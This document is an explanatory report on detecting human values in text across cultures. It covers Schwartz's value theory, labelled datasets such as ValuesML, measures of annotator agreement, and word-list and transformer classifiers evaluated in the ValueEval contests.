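# Computational models of human values and the identification of values in text across cultures

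## What are human values, and what does it mean to find them in a text?

Computational models of human values are programs that identify which values a text expresses, or that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar values get similar numbers. The list of values comes from psychology, and the methods come from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Political scientists can use these programs to track how parties frame an issue across thousands of speeches, and developers of AI systems can use them to check which values a chatbot's answers put forward. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, describe both uses, along with studies of public opinion in online communities.

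### Values, attitudes, norms and preferences

Most of this work uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values. His *Basic Human Values* defines them as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives.

Values differ from preferences, attitudes and norms. Consider a woman who takes the train to work. She likes a window seat, which is a preference because she ranks one particular thing above another, possibly for no reason. Her support for a tax on short flights is an attitude, a judgement about one specific object. She gives up her seat to an old man because people on that line expect it of passengers, and their expectation is a norm. Her support for the tax may also come from a value, concern for the natural environment, that also affects how she votes and heats her house.

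Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by their reach across situations, since attitudes and norms usually refer to particular actions or objects. People also rank their values, and the ranking matters more than the list because nearly everyone cares at least a little about safety and freedom. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* adds that a small number of values underlie a large number of attitudes, though not all of them. A person's attitude to skiing, for instance, need not come from any value.

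It is hard to infer a person's values from their attitudes. Schwartz analysed answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who were asked how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree. Those who gave priority to universalism, which includes tolerance, tended to agree, but so did those who gave priority to hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure. Two people can therefore agree with the same statement for different reasons, and a reader who sees only the statement cannot tell which reason applied.

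People also don't usually state their values. Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice sets two cherished values against each other. A politician who values security seldom writes "I value security" but may write about burglaries, leaving the reader to infer the value.

### Ten values on a circle, then nineteen

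Schwartz derived ten basic values from three needs that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people who never restrain their impulses cannot work together for long. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the ten into 19 narrower values.

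| Basic value | The goal behind it | Refined values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
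| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature | Concern (equality and justice); nature; tolerance |

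No one can prove that such a list is complete. Schwartz reports one decent test, in which researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought the list had missed in their own culture. The added items grouped with those for the existing ten values, and no eleventh value emerged.

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, seeking success for oneself (achievement) fits well with seeking authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Seeking success can get in the way of helping people who need it, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. People do pursue opposing values, but in separate acts.

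Two axes summarize the circle of values. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

Arranging the values in a circle allows predictions that a plain list would not. If voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations for the other eight values should decrease in order around the circle from universalism to security. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large collection of political texts with value labels, gives this as one reason for choosing Schwartz's theory. If the labels on a set of texts correctly identify values,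 compatible values should appear together more often than conflicting ones.

Schwartz and colleagues justify expanding the list from ten values to 19 with a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. Concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not. A single "security" score would have hidden this difference. The team tested the finer division by giving a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers supported the distinction between the 19 values and largely supported their predicted order around the circle.

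But the boundaries between values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz has held since 1992 that values form a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and that any division of it is somewhat arbitrary. For example, the 2012 team separated humility from the old tradition value and placed it on the border between conservation and self-transcendence, while Scharfbillig and colleagues count it under conformity when they fold the 19 values back into ten. Training a program to pick one of the 19 imposes sharp boundaries on this continuum, and the usual scoring methods penalise confusing neighbouring values as heavily as confusing opposite ones.

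### One value, different acts

People in two countries can share a value but associate it with different behaviour. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite environmental protection, which is widely valued but which people associate with saving water in Brazil and with recycling in the UK. Psychologists call these concrete acts instantiations of the value.

The example simplifies the findings of Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. They first asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the UK to describe situations in which a given value mattered. Some national differences appeared, but answers varied so much within each country that few of them were large.

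The team then reversed the task, showing 677 students in Brazil and the UK a set of acts and asking which value each one promoted. The British had mentioned sorting rubbish for recycling more often, yet 54 of 67 Brazilians matched it to protecting the environment, as did 42 of 43 Britons. The countries differ mostly in which act comes to mind first, and people recognise the other country's examples when they see them.

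That is encouraging for anyone who wants to label texts from many countries with one list of values, but there were exceptions. Of the Brazilian students, 84% matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline and 1% to freedom. Among the British, 13% chose self-discipline and 83% chose freedom. In Schwartz's scheme, self-discipline belongs to conformity and freedom to self-direction, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. Only five of the acts produced gaps this wide, but for those five a program could not learn a single label that would be correct in both countries.

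### Other schemes and surveys

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, deals with moral intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe these intuitions as reactions, typically to a perceived wrong, whereas Schwartz's values are general goals, some of which, such as power, few people would call moral. They also consider the cross-cultural evidence for the foundations more mixed than that for Schwartz's values.

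Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared the values of whole countries. He derived four dimensions from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970, and later work extended them to six: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (valuing competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each country gets one score per dimension. These scores are national averages and do not apply to an individual person or a single paragraph.

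The World Values Survey has interviewed national samples since 1981 about religion, family, work and politics. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into two axes and plotted countries on them. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival (economic and physical security first) to self-expression. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner of this Inglehart-Welzel map. To test whether a language model leans towards one culture, researchers often place its answers on the map.

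GLOBE, a project that the management scholar Robert House started in the 1990s, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies on nine dimensions, several of which resemble Hofstede's. For each dimension, the managers rated both how things are in their society and how they should be.

The PVQ-RR, the revised form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, measures Schwartz's 19 values in individuals. Like the 2012 questionnaire, it has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, each describing someone to whom a certain goal is important. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating before comparing scores, because some people agree with everything and the aim is to find which values they rate above the rest.

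### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "value identification" and similar phrases for at least three tasks, and a good score on one is not evidence of good performance on the others.

Value detection is the task of naming the values in a text. The input is a sentence or document, and the output is a set of labels from a fixed list, often Schwartz's 19 values. A sentence may express several values or none.

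UniVaR, a method for turning language models' answers into vectors, treats each model-language pair (say, ChatGPT answering in French) as having its own values. The test is to identify which pair produced an answer from the answer's vector. Unlike value detection, this requires no value labels. The UniVaR paper calls the task value identification, but this report calls it the UniVaR identification test. Yeste and Rosso also distinguish UniVaR from value detection, and group it with work on the values of the models themselves.

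The remaining task is to estimate what a population values, for example how much weight people in the Netherlands give to tradition. The traditional method is to survey a sample of them. Newer attempts use what people write, or a language model's predictions of the survey answers.

If ChatGPT, writing in French, advises someone to take in an elderly parent, a value detector should output something like benevolence–caring. On the UniVaR identification test, the correct answer is "ChatGPT, French", whatever the advice was. One answer from an American company's chatbot cannot establish how much French people value caring for their parents.

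Existing evidence suggests that counting the values expressed in a country's texts is not a reliable way to identify the country's priorities. According to Hanel and colleagues, benevolence, universalism and self-direction rank highest in surveys across more than 50 countries, while power and tradition rank lowest. Yet power is among the most frequent values in the political texts that Scharfbillig and colleagues labelled. Politicians write about power and security because politics is about those things. A second difficulty is that values do not differ much between countries. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation in values between individuals.

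### Labelling a sentence by hand

Here is an invented sentence from a political speech: "The new border law keeps the country safe, but it leaves refugees who have done nothing wrong locked up without a hearing."

The first half expresses security–societal, the safety and stability of the wider society. The speaker presents this value as fulfilled, so the label is "attained". In the second half, the speaker complains about injustice towards people outside their own group, which expresses universalism–concern. The speaker presents this value as thwarted, so the label is "constrained".

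Other readings are possible. Locking people up also restricts their freedom of action, so one reader might add self-direction–action, constrained. Another might see the word "law" and think of conformity–rules, though the sentence does not praise anyone for obeying. Scharfbillig and colleagues told their annotators to prioritize the value that the text expresses most directly. By that rule, "done nothing wrong" and "without a hearing" point to justice. The annotators could also mark a value as undecided if the text did not make clear whether it was attained or constrained.

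"Constrained" does not mean that the speaker rejects the value. If anything, the speaker is complaining that the value is being restricted. An opponent who thinks the law too weak might say that it "leaves us all exposed", which would also be labelled security–societal, but as constrained. A program that outputs only "security" would give both speakers the same label.

Even with the extra mark, a label can hide a disagreement. The University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree* describes a small labelling experiment in which one text concerns politicians who are sceptical of self-driving cars. Both sides of that debate could be promoting independence, either from AI by keeping the cars off the road or through AI by allowing them on it.

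For a computer, the labels on the border sentence become a row of 19 numbers, with a 1 for each of the two values present and a 0 for each of the other 17.

### Embeddings and how to test them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. With two, "More police on our streets" might become (0.8, 0.2), "Longer sentences for burglars" (0.9, 0.1), and "Let artists paint what they like" (0.1, 0.9). The two texts on crime are about 0.14 apart, while "Longer sentences for burglars" and the text on art are about 1.13 apart. In a value embedding, short distances should mean similar values. But the two texts on crime also share a topic, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they are close because of their topic or their values.

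Researchers test what information an embedding holds by leaving it fixed and running a simple classifier on it. One such classifier, k nearest neighbours (k-NN), gives a new text the most common label among the k labelled texts closest to it. We can add a fourth sentence, "Teach children to question their teachers", at (0.5, 0.6). We label this sentence and the one on art "self-direction", and the two on crime "security". A new text lands at (0.7, 0.3). With k = 3, its neighbours are the two security sentences and the one about children, so k-NN labels it security by two votes to one.

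A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the vector, adds up the weighted numbers, and compares the total with a cut-off. In the toy example, a probe could subtract the second number from the first and choose security if the result is above zero. This rule gets all four labelled sentences right and gives the new text 0.4, so the new text is again classified as security. A successful probe shows that the information is in the vectors and easy to extract, but not that the vectors are mainly about it. The same vectors may allow an equally good probe for language or text length.

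### Scoring labels and annotators

Suppose 12 sentences in a test set express security, and a detector flags 10 sentences, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 6/10 = 0.6. Its recall, the share of the real cases it found, is 6/12 = 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.55 here. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, so it does not help to flag every sentence or to flag only the safest one.

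Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the values. It matters because some values are very rare. If five sentences in 1,000 express hedonism, a detector that never labels a sentence as hedonism is right about hedonism 99.5% of the time, but its F1 for hedonism is zero. With 19 values, a detector that is perfect on 18 and misses one completely gets a macro F1 of 18/19, or about 0.95, whether the missed value is the rarest or the most common.

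All these scores use human labels as the correct answers, so it matters how much the labelers agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this while correcting for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Scharfbillig and colleagues mention 0.667 as a commonly cited threshold.

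Two annotators might mark ten sentences as "security" or "not security". If they agree on eight, four of each kind, and disagree on the other two, the observed disagreement is 0.2. Together they have given 20 labels, ten of each kind, and two labels drawn at random from these would differ 53% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

If the annotators again agree on eight of the ten sentences, but label all eight "not security", the pool holds 18 "not security" labels and two "security" labels. Two labels drawn at random would differ only 19% of the time. The annotators still agree on 80% of the sentences, but never that a sentence expresses security, and alpha drops to about −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

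## How do people label the values in a text, and how often do they agree?

For *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) had people label 5,270 short arguments for Schwartz's values. Each argument has a conclusion and a premise for or against it. In one, the speaker supports an austerity regime because it would reduce the country's deficit. This was the first large set of arguments labeled for these values, and agreement between the labelers averaged an alpha of 0.49.

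The annotators answered 54 yes-or-no questions about each argument, one for each value on a list. For the austerity argument, they imagined someone asking the speaker why a smaller deficit is good, and decided whether the speaker might reply "because it is good to have no debts". They did the same for having a stable society, being polite, and the other values. The argument received the labels "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

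Most of the 54 values come from the survey items behind Schwartz's theory, and the team added nine from other lists. All 54 fall into 20 categories: Schwartz's 19 values plus universalism–objectivity, which covers being logical and having an objective view.

Three crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, labelled each argument, giving about 850,000 answers in total. They spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question. Kiesel and colleagues think most of the disagreement came from handling 54 values at once, since annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. The team combined the answers into a single set of labels using a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable.

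All the crowdworkers were in the United States, although 250 of the arguments came from African, Chinese and Indian websites. So the alpha of 0.49 measures how much people in one country agree when they label these texts. The team warns that a reader from one culture may misread the values in a text from another.

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 9,324 arguments from six sources. The new sources include sayings from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and comments on an EU website for citizens' proposals. But 7,368 arguments, or 79%, still come from one source about controversial topics in the US.

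ValueNet, another set of labelled texts, deals with more ordinary situations, such as whether to say "I miss mom". *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 21,000 one-sentence social scenarios labelled for Schwartz's ten original values. The labels are scores from −1 to +1, so they show whether a scenario goes with or against a value, which the argument labels do not. But a ValueNet scenario has no premise giving the speaker's reason, as an argument does, so the annotator has to supply the link between the situation and the value.

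### The making of ValuesML

For ValuesML, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited researchers who study values, mostly from psychology and other social sciences. Between May 2023 and April 2024, 66 of them annotated 2,648 texts in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The texts were 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties, with a total of 74,231 sentences. A text's language only roughly indicates its country. For example, the English news articles are mostly Irish, while the English manifestos are British and American.

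For each of the seven EU languages in ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues drew 32,500 news articles at random and narrowed them down to about 600 on topics such as immigration, health and defence. The leader of each language team then picked out those that seemed "value-laden". This was meant to save experts' scarce time, because earlier work suggested that only about a third of texts contain any identifiable value. The share of sentences that express a value is therefore probably higher in ValuesML than in ordinary news.

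The annotators studied a written guide and practised on flashcards. Each card showed a sentence with several candidate values, and the cards became harder over four levels. The annotators then all labelled the same speech, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address. The leaders of the language teams met every week to settle difficult cases, and the core team added the decisions to the guide.

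To annotate a text, an expert highlighted a passage (usually no longer than a sentence), chose one or more of the 19 values, and marked each as attained, constrained or undecided. Two experts annotated 82% of the texts, and one expert annotated 12%.

One of 21 curators then turned the annotations into a final version. If two annotators had highlighted the same passage and given it the same value and attainment mark, the label stood. If neither had highlighted a passage, it counted as expressing no value. Otherwise, the curator consulted the guide and earlier decisions, then picked a label, changed the boundaries of the passage or deleted the annotation.

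In the finished data, security–societal is the most common value, at 8.6% of sentences, followed by achievement (6.3%) and conformity–rules (6.1%). Humility appears in 0.2%, or about 150 sentences across nine languages. Most values appear more often as attained than as constrained, partly because annotators were instructed to prefer "attained" when in doubt. Security is the exception, perhaps because politicians and journalists often describe it as under threat.

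The number of values people find in a text depends heavily on their instructions. Only about 6% of ValuesML sentences are labeled with more than one value, whereas about 90% of the arguments in the main part of the 2023 collection have at least two of the 20 categories. Arguments do express more values than news sentences, but the labeling procedures also widened the gap. The crowdworkers who labeled the arguments considered each value separately and asked only whether it *might* be the speaker's reason, while the experts who labeled ValuesML looked for the dominant value.

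### Agreement among the experts

The experts' alpha was 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 refined ones, both below the common threshold of 0.667. The table also gives the share of sentences with at least one value, which comes from *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition that used the data.

| Language | Sentences | With any value | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, 19 values |
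|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4,650 | 30.4% | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| English | 10,305 | 30.6% | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| Dutch | 10,982 | 36.6% | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Turkish | 11,133 | 47.3% | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| German | 9,183 | 53.3% | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Greek | 7,349 | 61.5% | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| Italian | 6,379 | 63.2% | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Bulgarian | 6,919 | 64.1% | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Hebrew | 7,331 | 85.9% | 0.557 | 0.533 |
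| All | 74,231 | 51.2% | 0.546 | 0.486 |

If annotators used each value about as often as it appears in the finished data, then by a rough calculation, an alpha of 0.486 means that two experts chose the same one of the 19 values for about 53% of the passages they both highlighted. Merging the 19 values into ten broader groups raises this to only about 61%, so most disagreements were between values in different groups, not between closely related ones such as security–personal and security–societal. For example, one expert chose universalism–concern and the other chose security–societal for a passage saying that a rule change will put more qualified drivers behind the wheel and get children to school safely.

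The experts' figures, which look no better than the crowdworkers' 0.49, are not comparable with it. The crowdworkers' alpha covers every value for every argument, including values that all three annotators rejected, whereas the experts' alpha covers only passages that both experts highlighted, with at least half of the words in common. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts' alpha was about 0.1 higher than non-experts'.

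Because alpha is calculated only on passages that both readers highlighted, the published alphas measure agreement about *which* value a passage expresses. They don't measure agreement about whether it expresses a value at all, which is where the nine languages differ most. Suppose one expert highlights six sentences in an article, and a colleague highlights only three of those six and assigns them the same values. Alpha is a perfect 1, even though the two disagree about whether the other three sentences express any value.

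### Why the Hebrew texts have so many more labels than the French

The annotators found a value in 86% of Hebrew sentences and 30% of French ones. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that media coverage, writing conventions and annotators' sensitivity may all contribute to such differences. Their published figures allow some rough tests.

Article selection could explain part of the Hebrew figure. The Hebrew team rejected so many articles as irrelevant that it had to fetch more, and it kept 214 of roughly 1,100. Such strict selection might leave only the articles with the most values. But selection does not explain the figures for the other languages well. The Dutch and Greek teams each started with about 600 articles and kept 293 and 298, yet 37% of the Dutch sentences contain a value, compared with 61% of the Greek ones. The English team kept twice as many articles as the French team from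 a pool of about the same size, yet the share of sentences with a value is the same in both languages.

Differences in topic also matter. National defence accounts for 22% of the Hebrew articles and 6% of the French, which probably helps explain why 17% of Hebrew sentences express security–societal, against 6.5% of French ones. But Hebrew has the higher rate for 18 of the 19 values, all except hedonism. Power–dominance is five times as common in Hebrew as in French, and achievement is four times as common. The larger share of defence articles seems unlikely to explain all of these differences.

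The habits of the annotation teams are a more promising explanation. Each team had between four and ten annotators, who discussed difficult cases together every two weeks and probably developed their own conventions. The Greek team seems to have done so for conformity–interpersonal, the value of not upsetting others. It labelled 4.6% of sentences with this value, while no other team went above 1.6%.

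Examples from a check across languages suggest why. Greek annotators gave this label to two sentences about diplomacy, one about Ukraine and Britain signing a trade agreement and the other about an American official urging Turkey to reduce tensions. A German annotator labelled another diplomatic act, Turkey's wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian presidents together, as universalism–tolerance. The language leaders reviewed such mismatches together, but large differences remained in the finished data. For instance, stimulation appears in 7.2% of Italian sentences and 0.4% of Dutch ones.

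If teams have their own conventions, high agreement within a team is weaker evidence than it seems. The Greek team has the highest alpha, but a shared convention that differs from the other teams' would produce the same result. The annotators' personal values are a less likely cause, because Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between those values and the labels.

Israeli and French politicians and journalists may still write differently, but to isolate those differences, researchers would need several teams to label the same texts. ValuesML includes one such text, the von der Leyen speech, though the teams discussed their annotations of it within each language group. Comparing how many of its sentences each team highlighted would show how much of the gap comes from the annotators. Until then, we can't treat the percentages in the table as measurements of national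 cultures. A program trained on all nine languages may also learn the teams' habits along with the values.

### Do the labels follow Schwartz's circle?

Scharfbillig and colleagues checked whether compatible values appear together more often than conflicting ones. For each pair, they calculated how often one value appears in sentences that contain the other, relative to how often it appears overall. A ratio of 1 would be expected by chance. Only four pairs exceed 1 because annotators normally chose a single value per sentence, so the ratios are useful for comparing pairs with one another.

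Some results fit the theory. Stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours on the circle, have a ratio of 1.42, and conformity has low ratios with achievement (0.26) and stimulation (0.27). But the highest ratio, 2.41, is between hedonism and tradition, which are not neighbours. The paper attributes this to passages about festivals and national celebrations, where people enjoy themselves and keep up old customs at the same time.

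They conclude that the pattern broadly matches the circle, which seems generous. Conformity sits next to tradition and security, but its ratios with them (0.33 and 0.49) are lower than its ratio with self-direction (0.64), which is on the opposite side. Power likewise appears less often with its neighbours, achievement (0.47) and security (0.45), than with its opposites, benevolence (0.55) and universalism (0.52).

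The labels may still be correct. Opposing values are hard to pursue in one act, but a writer can easily mention both in one sentence, often to complain that one is being sacrificed for the other. The invented sentence about the border law is an example, with security and universalism as the opposing values. A fairer test would count only the pairs in which both values are attained.

A second check, on political parties, gave results closer to what one would expect. Liberal parties score highest on self-direction and achievement, conservative parties on tradition, ecological parties on universalism–nature, and nationalist and radical right-wing parties on power and conformity. The team got these scores by applying a program trained on ValuesML to manifestos from seven countries, so the check tests the labels and the program together. Parts of the check are also easy to pass, because a program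 that only recognised the topic of the environment would find plenty of universalism–nature in an ecological party's manifesto.

### Whose value is it?

A ValuesML label applies to a passage and isn't tied to the person who holds the value. That is a problem in news reports, where one sentence may describe several people with different aims. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEVU, a benchmark of 2,865 English articles that assigns values to the actors in a story. In an article about a knife attack at the Paris police headquarters, the attacker gets a "contradictory" label for acting against "have a safe country", while the authorities who respond get "aligned" labels for values such as "be responsible".

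The benchmark divides each article into small events, such as the attacker entering the building or the police searching his home, and groups related events into longer episodes. Each actor can have different values in different events. There are 168,061 labels in all, far more than people could write by hand on a small budget, so three language models first proposed values for each actor independently. Any value that all three proposed became a label. A second group of three models answered yes or no to each remaining proposal. Wang and colleagues accepted proposals with three yeses, rejected those with three noes, and sent the rest to student annotators, who had to approve a label unanimously for it to be kept. The models settled 91% of the final labels and the students 9%.

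In a later audit, five students examined 285 samples and judged about 84% of the values correct. That is reassuring, but the students saw each proposed value before deciding whether the evidence supported it, and agreeing with a suggestion is easier than coming up with the same value unprompted. The figure also doesn't account for values that all the models missed, and it can't be compared with ValuesML's alphas.

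### Is disagreement an error?

NEVU removes disagreement at nearly every step. Before labelling, a language model screened out highly sensitive stories whose values people with different points of view might interpret very differently. A disputed label was then kept only if all the students accepted it. Scharfbillig and colleagues say disagreement partly reflects real ambiguity and should not count only as measurement error. They still had curators reduce every case to one answer, which they admit may favour consistent readings over legitimate variation.

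Researchers have good reasons to want a single answer when labelers disagree. A program needs something to learn from, and some disagreements are plainly mistakes, such as when a hurried crowdworker confuses two of 54 values. Researchers also couldn't compare texts in nine languages without a common standard.

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues argue in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) that merging annotators' labels throws away information about readers. In the 2023 collection, one argument for a multi-party system is that it would bring new ideas to the fore. One annotator labelled this universalism, and another labelled it achievement and security–personal. Neither obviously misread it, since the first may have been thinking of equal opportunities for everyone and the second of a government that solves problems better.

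The team tested whether a program could predict such disagreements from the text alone. They used the raw labels of four annotators for eight common values, and counted an argument as subjective for a value if the four did not all agree. They first trained programs to imitate each annotator and then compared their predictions. This did worse than guessing, with an average F1 of at most 0.36 against 0.51 for random answers. Training a program directly on whether the annotators had disagreed worked much better, and the best version reached 0.80.

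This result is evidence that the disagreements are not all random slips, because random slips could not be predicted from the text. But they may not be differences of interpretation, since a badly worded argument or a vague definition of a value would also cause predictable confusion. Also, many arguments have nothing to do with a given value, such as achievement, so all four annotators answer no. A program could score well by learning which arguments are even loosely related to achievement, without learning why people read them differently.

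Better evidence would come from testing whether the way a person reads some texts helps to predict how they read others, as it should if their interpretations reflect a stable outlook. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried this with five computer science students, who labelled the values in 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. The students also labelled each comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic, which form the acronym in the title.

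The students hardly agreed on values. Their Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.014. Their kappa for topics was 0.51, so they were at least reading the comments in roughly the same way. The instructions explain some of the disagreement about values, because the team told the students that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. The students also had none of ValuesML's flashcards or weekly meetings, and only one of them was more than slightly familiar with labelling values.

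The team then asked a language model to predict each student's value labels. The model's F1 averaged 0.22 with no information about the student, and only 0.24 when it was given the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the same comment. The average rose to 0.35 when the model also saw nine similar comments with all of the student's labels.

Those nine examples included the student's value labels, so some of the improvement may come from seeing which values the student tends to pick. That can't explain all of it, because when the team kept the value labels but left out three of the other four kinds of label, the average never rose above 0.25. The improvement seems to have required the full set. However, the study covered only five students and lacked the obvious control, examples with value labels alone.

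The model best predicted the labels of the student who knew most about labelling values, with an F1 of 0.44. Dobrinoiu and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the theory made this student's labels more systematic. If so, some of what looks like personal interpretation in the other four students' labels may be uncertainty about what the labels mean, which training would reduce. Asking people to label the same texts again a few weeks later could test this, since readers who were guessing should change their labels more often than readers with a real interpretation.

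## How do word lists and trained classifiers detect values, and how accurate are they?

The oldest way to detect values by computer is to count words. In 2008 the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues published lists of words for Schwartz's ten values, intended for archives such as old newspapers. In 2020 Vladimir Ponizovskiy and colleagues published a longer set, the Personal Values Dictionary. A word list needs no labelled examples, and anyone can check which words gave a text its score.

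A text's score for a value is usually the fraction of its words that are on that value's word list. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses this formula for several lists. For example, if the list for self-direction contains "freedom", "choose" and "independent", the sentence "We want the freedom to choose our own schools" scores 2/9, or 0.22, because two of its nine words are on the list.

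A word list that counts "freedom" as a sign of self-direction gives "The Freedom Party lost two seats on the council" a score of 0.11, although the sentence only reports an election result. "Freedom from fear begins with more police" scores 0.14, although the speaker wants security. "Nobody should need permission to speak" scores zero, although it clearly appeals to self-direction. Some of these errors cancel out over a long text, so word lists suit a newspaper archive better than a single sentence. But other errors accumulate, so a newspaper that writes about a Freedom Party every day will seem to value self-direction highly.

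### From a sentence to a set of labels

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Nearly all recent ones start from a transformer (such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa), a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. It represents each word as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "freedom" gets one vector in "Freedom Party" and another in "freedom to choose". Researchers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on sentences with value labels.

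The classifier that Yeste and Rosso built on DeBERTa turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. A final layer computes a raw score for each of the 19 values by multiplying these numbers by learned weights and adding the results. The function 1/(1 + e^−x) then converts each raw score x into a probability. The 19 probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a sentence can express several values or none.

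Suppose a program gives the invented sentence about a border law that keeps the country safe but locks up innocent refugees without a hearing raw scores of 0.5 for security–societal, −0.6 for universalism–concern and −1.3 for conformity–rules, with far lower scores for everything else. The corresponding probabilities are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.21. The program outputs the labels whose probabilities are above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives only security–societal, while lowering it to 0.3 adds universalism–concern, producing the two labels a careful annotator would give.

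During training, the penalty for each value is −ln(p) if the annotators marked the value and −ln(1 − p) if they did not, where p is the probability the program gave it. Here the penalty is 1.05 for universalism–concern and only 0.24 for conformity–rules. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty over 44,758 sentences. Another 14,904 sentences are used to choose the threshold, and 14,569 are held out for the final test. All sentences from one article go into the same set.

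Most values are absent from most sentences, so the network learns to give low probabilities even to values that are present. Lowering the threshold for counting a value as present can therefore improve detection. When Yeste and Rosso lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, macro F1 rose from 0.281 to 0.311 without further training.

### Why accuracy misleads

As with hedonism, a program that never outputs Humility is almost always right, because annotators marked it in only 31 of the 14,569 test sentences. Accuracy can also rank a less useful program higher. A program that found 10 of the 31 sentences and raised 40 false alarms would make 61 mistakes instead of 31. Its accuracy would be lower (99.6% against 99.8%), even though the other program finds none of the 31. Its F1 would be 0.25, against 0 for the other program.

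The average sentence has only 0.58 labels across all 19 values, so a program that never assigns a label gets 97% of the yes-or-no decisions right.

Macro F1 avoids this problem, but a handful of sentences can shift it. Ten correct answers on Humility can raise that value's F1 from 0 to 0.25, which adds 0.013 to macro F1. Several published improvements are no bigger than that.

### The 2023 contest: values behind arguments

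Two contests named ValueEval compared many programs on the same texts. In 2023, Kiesel and colleagues gave 39 teams the collection of short arguments described earlier and asked them to identify which of 20 value categories each argument draws on. Teams had 5,393 arguments for training, and the main test used 1,576 others. Arguments with the same conclusion went into the same set, so a program could not score well just by memorizing a debate from the training data.

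The organisers supplied two baselines. One assigns every value to every argument and scored 0.26. It scores surprisingly well for a program that ignores the text because some values are very common in these arguments. Universalism–concern applies to more than a third of them, so assigning it to every argument gives an F1 of 0.54. The other, a plain fine-tuned BERT, scored 0.42.

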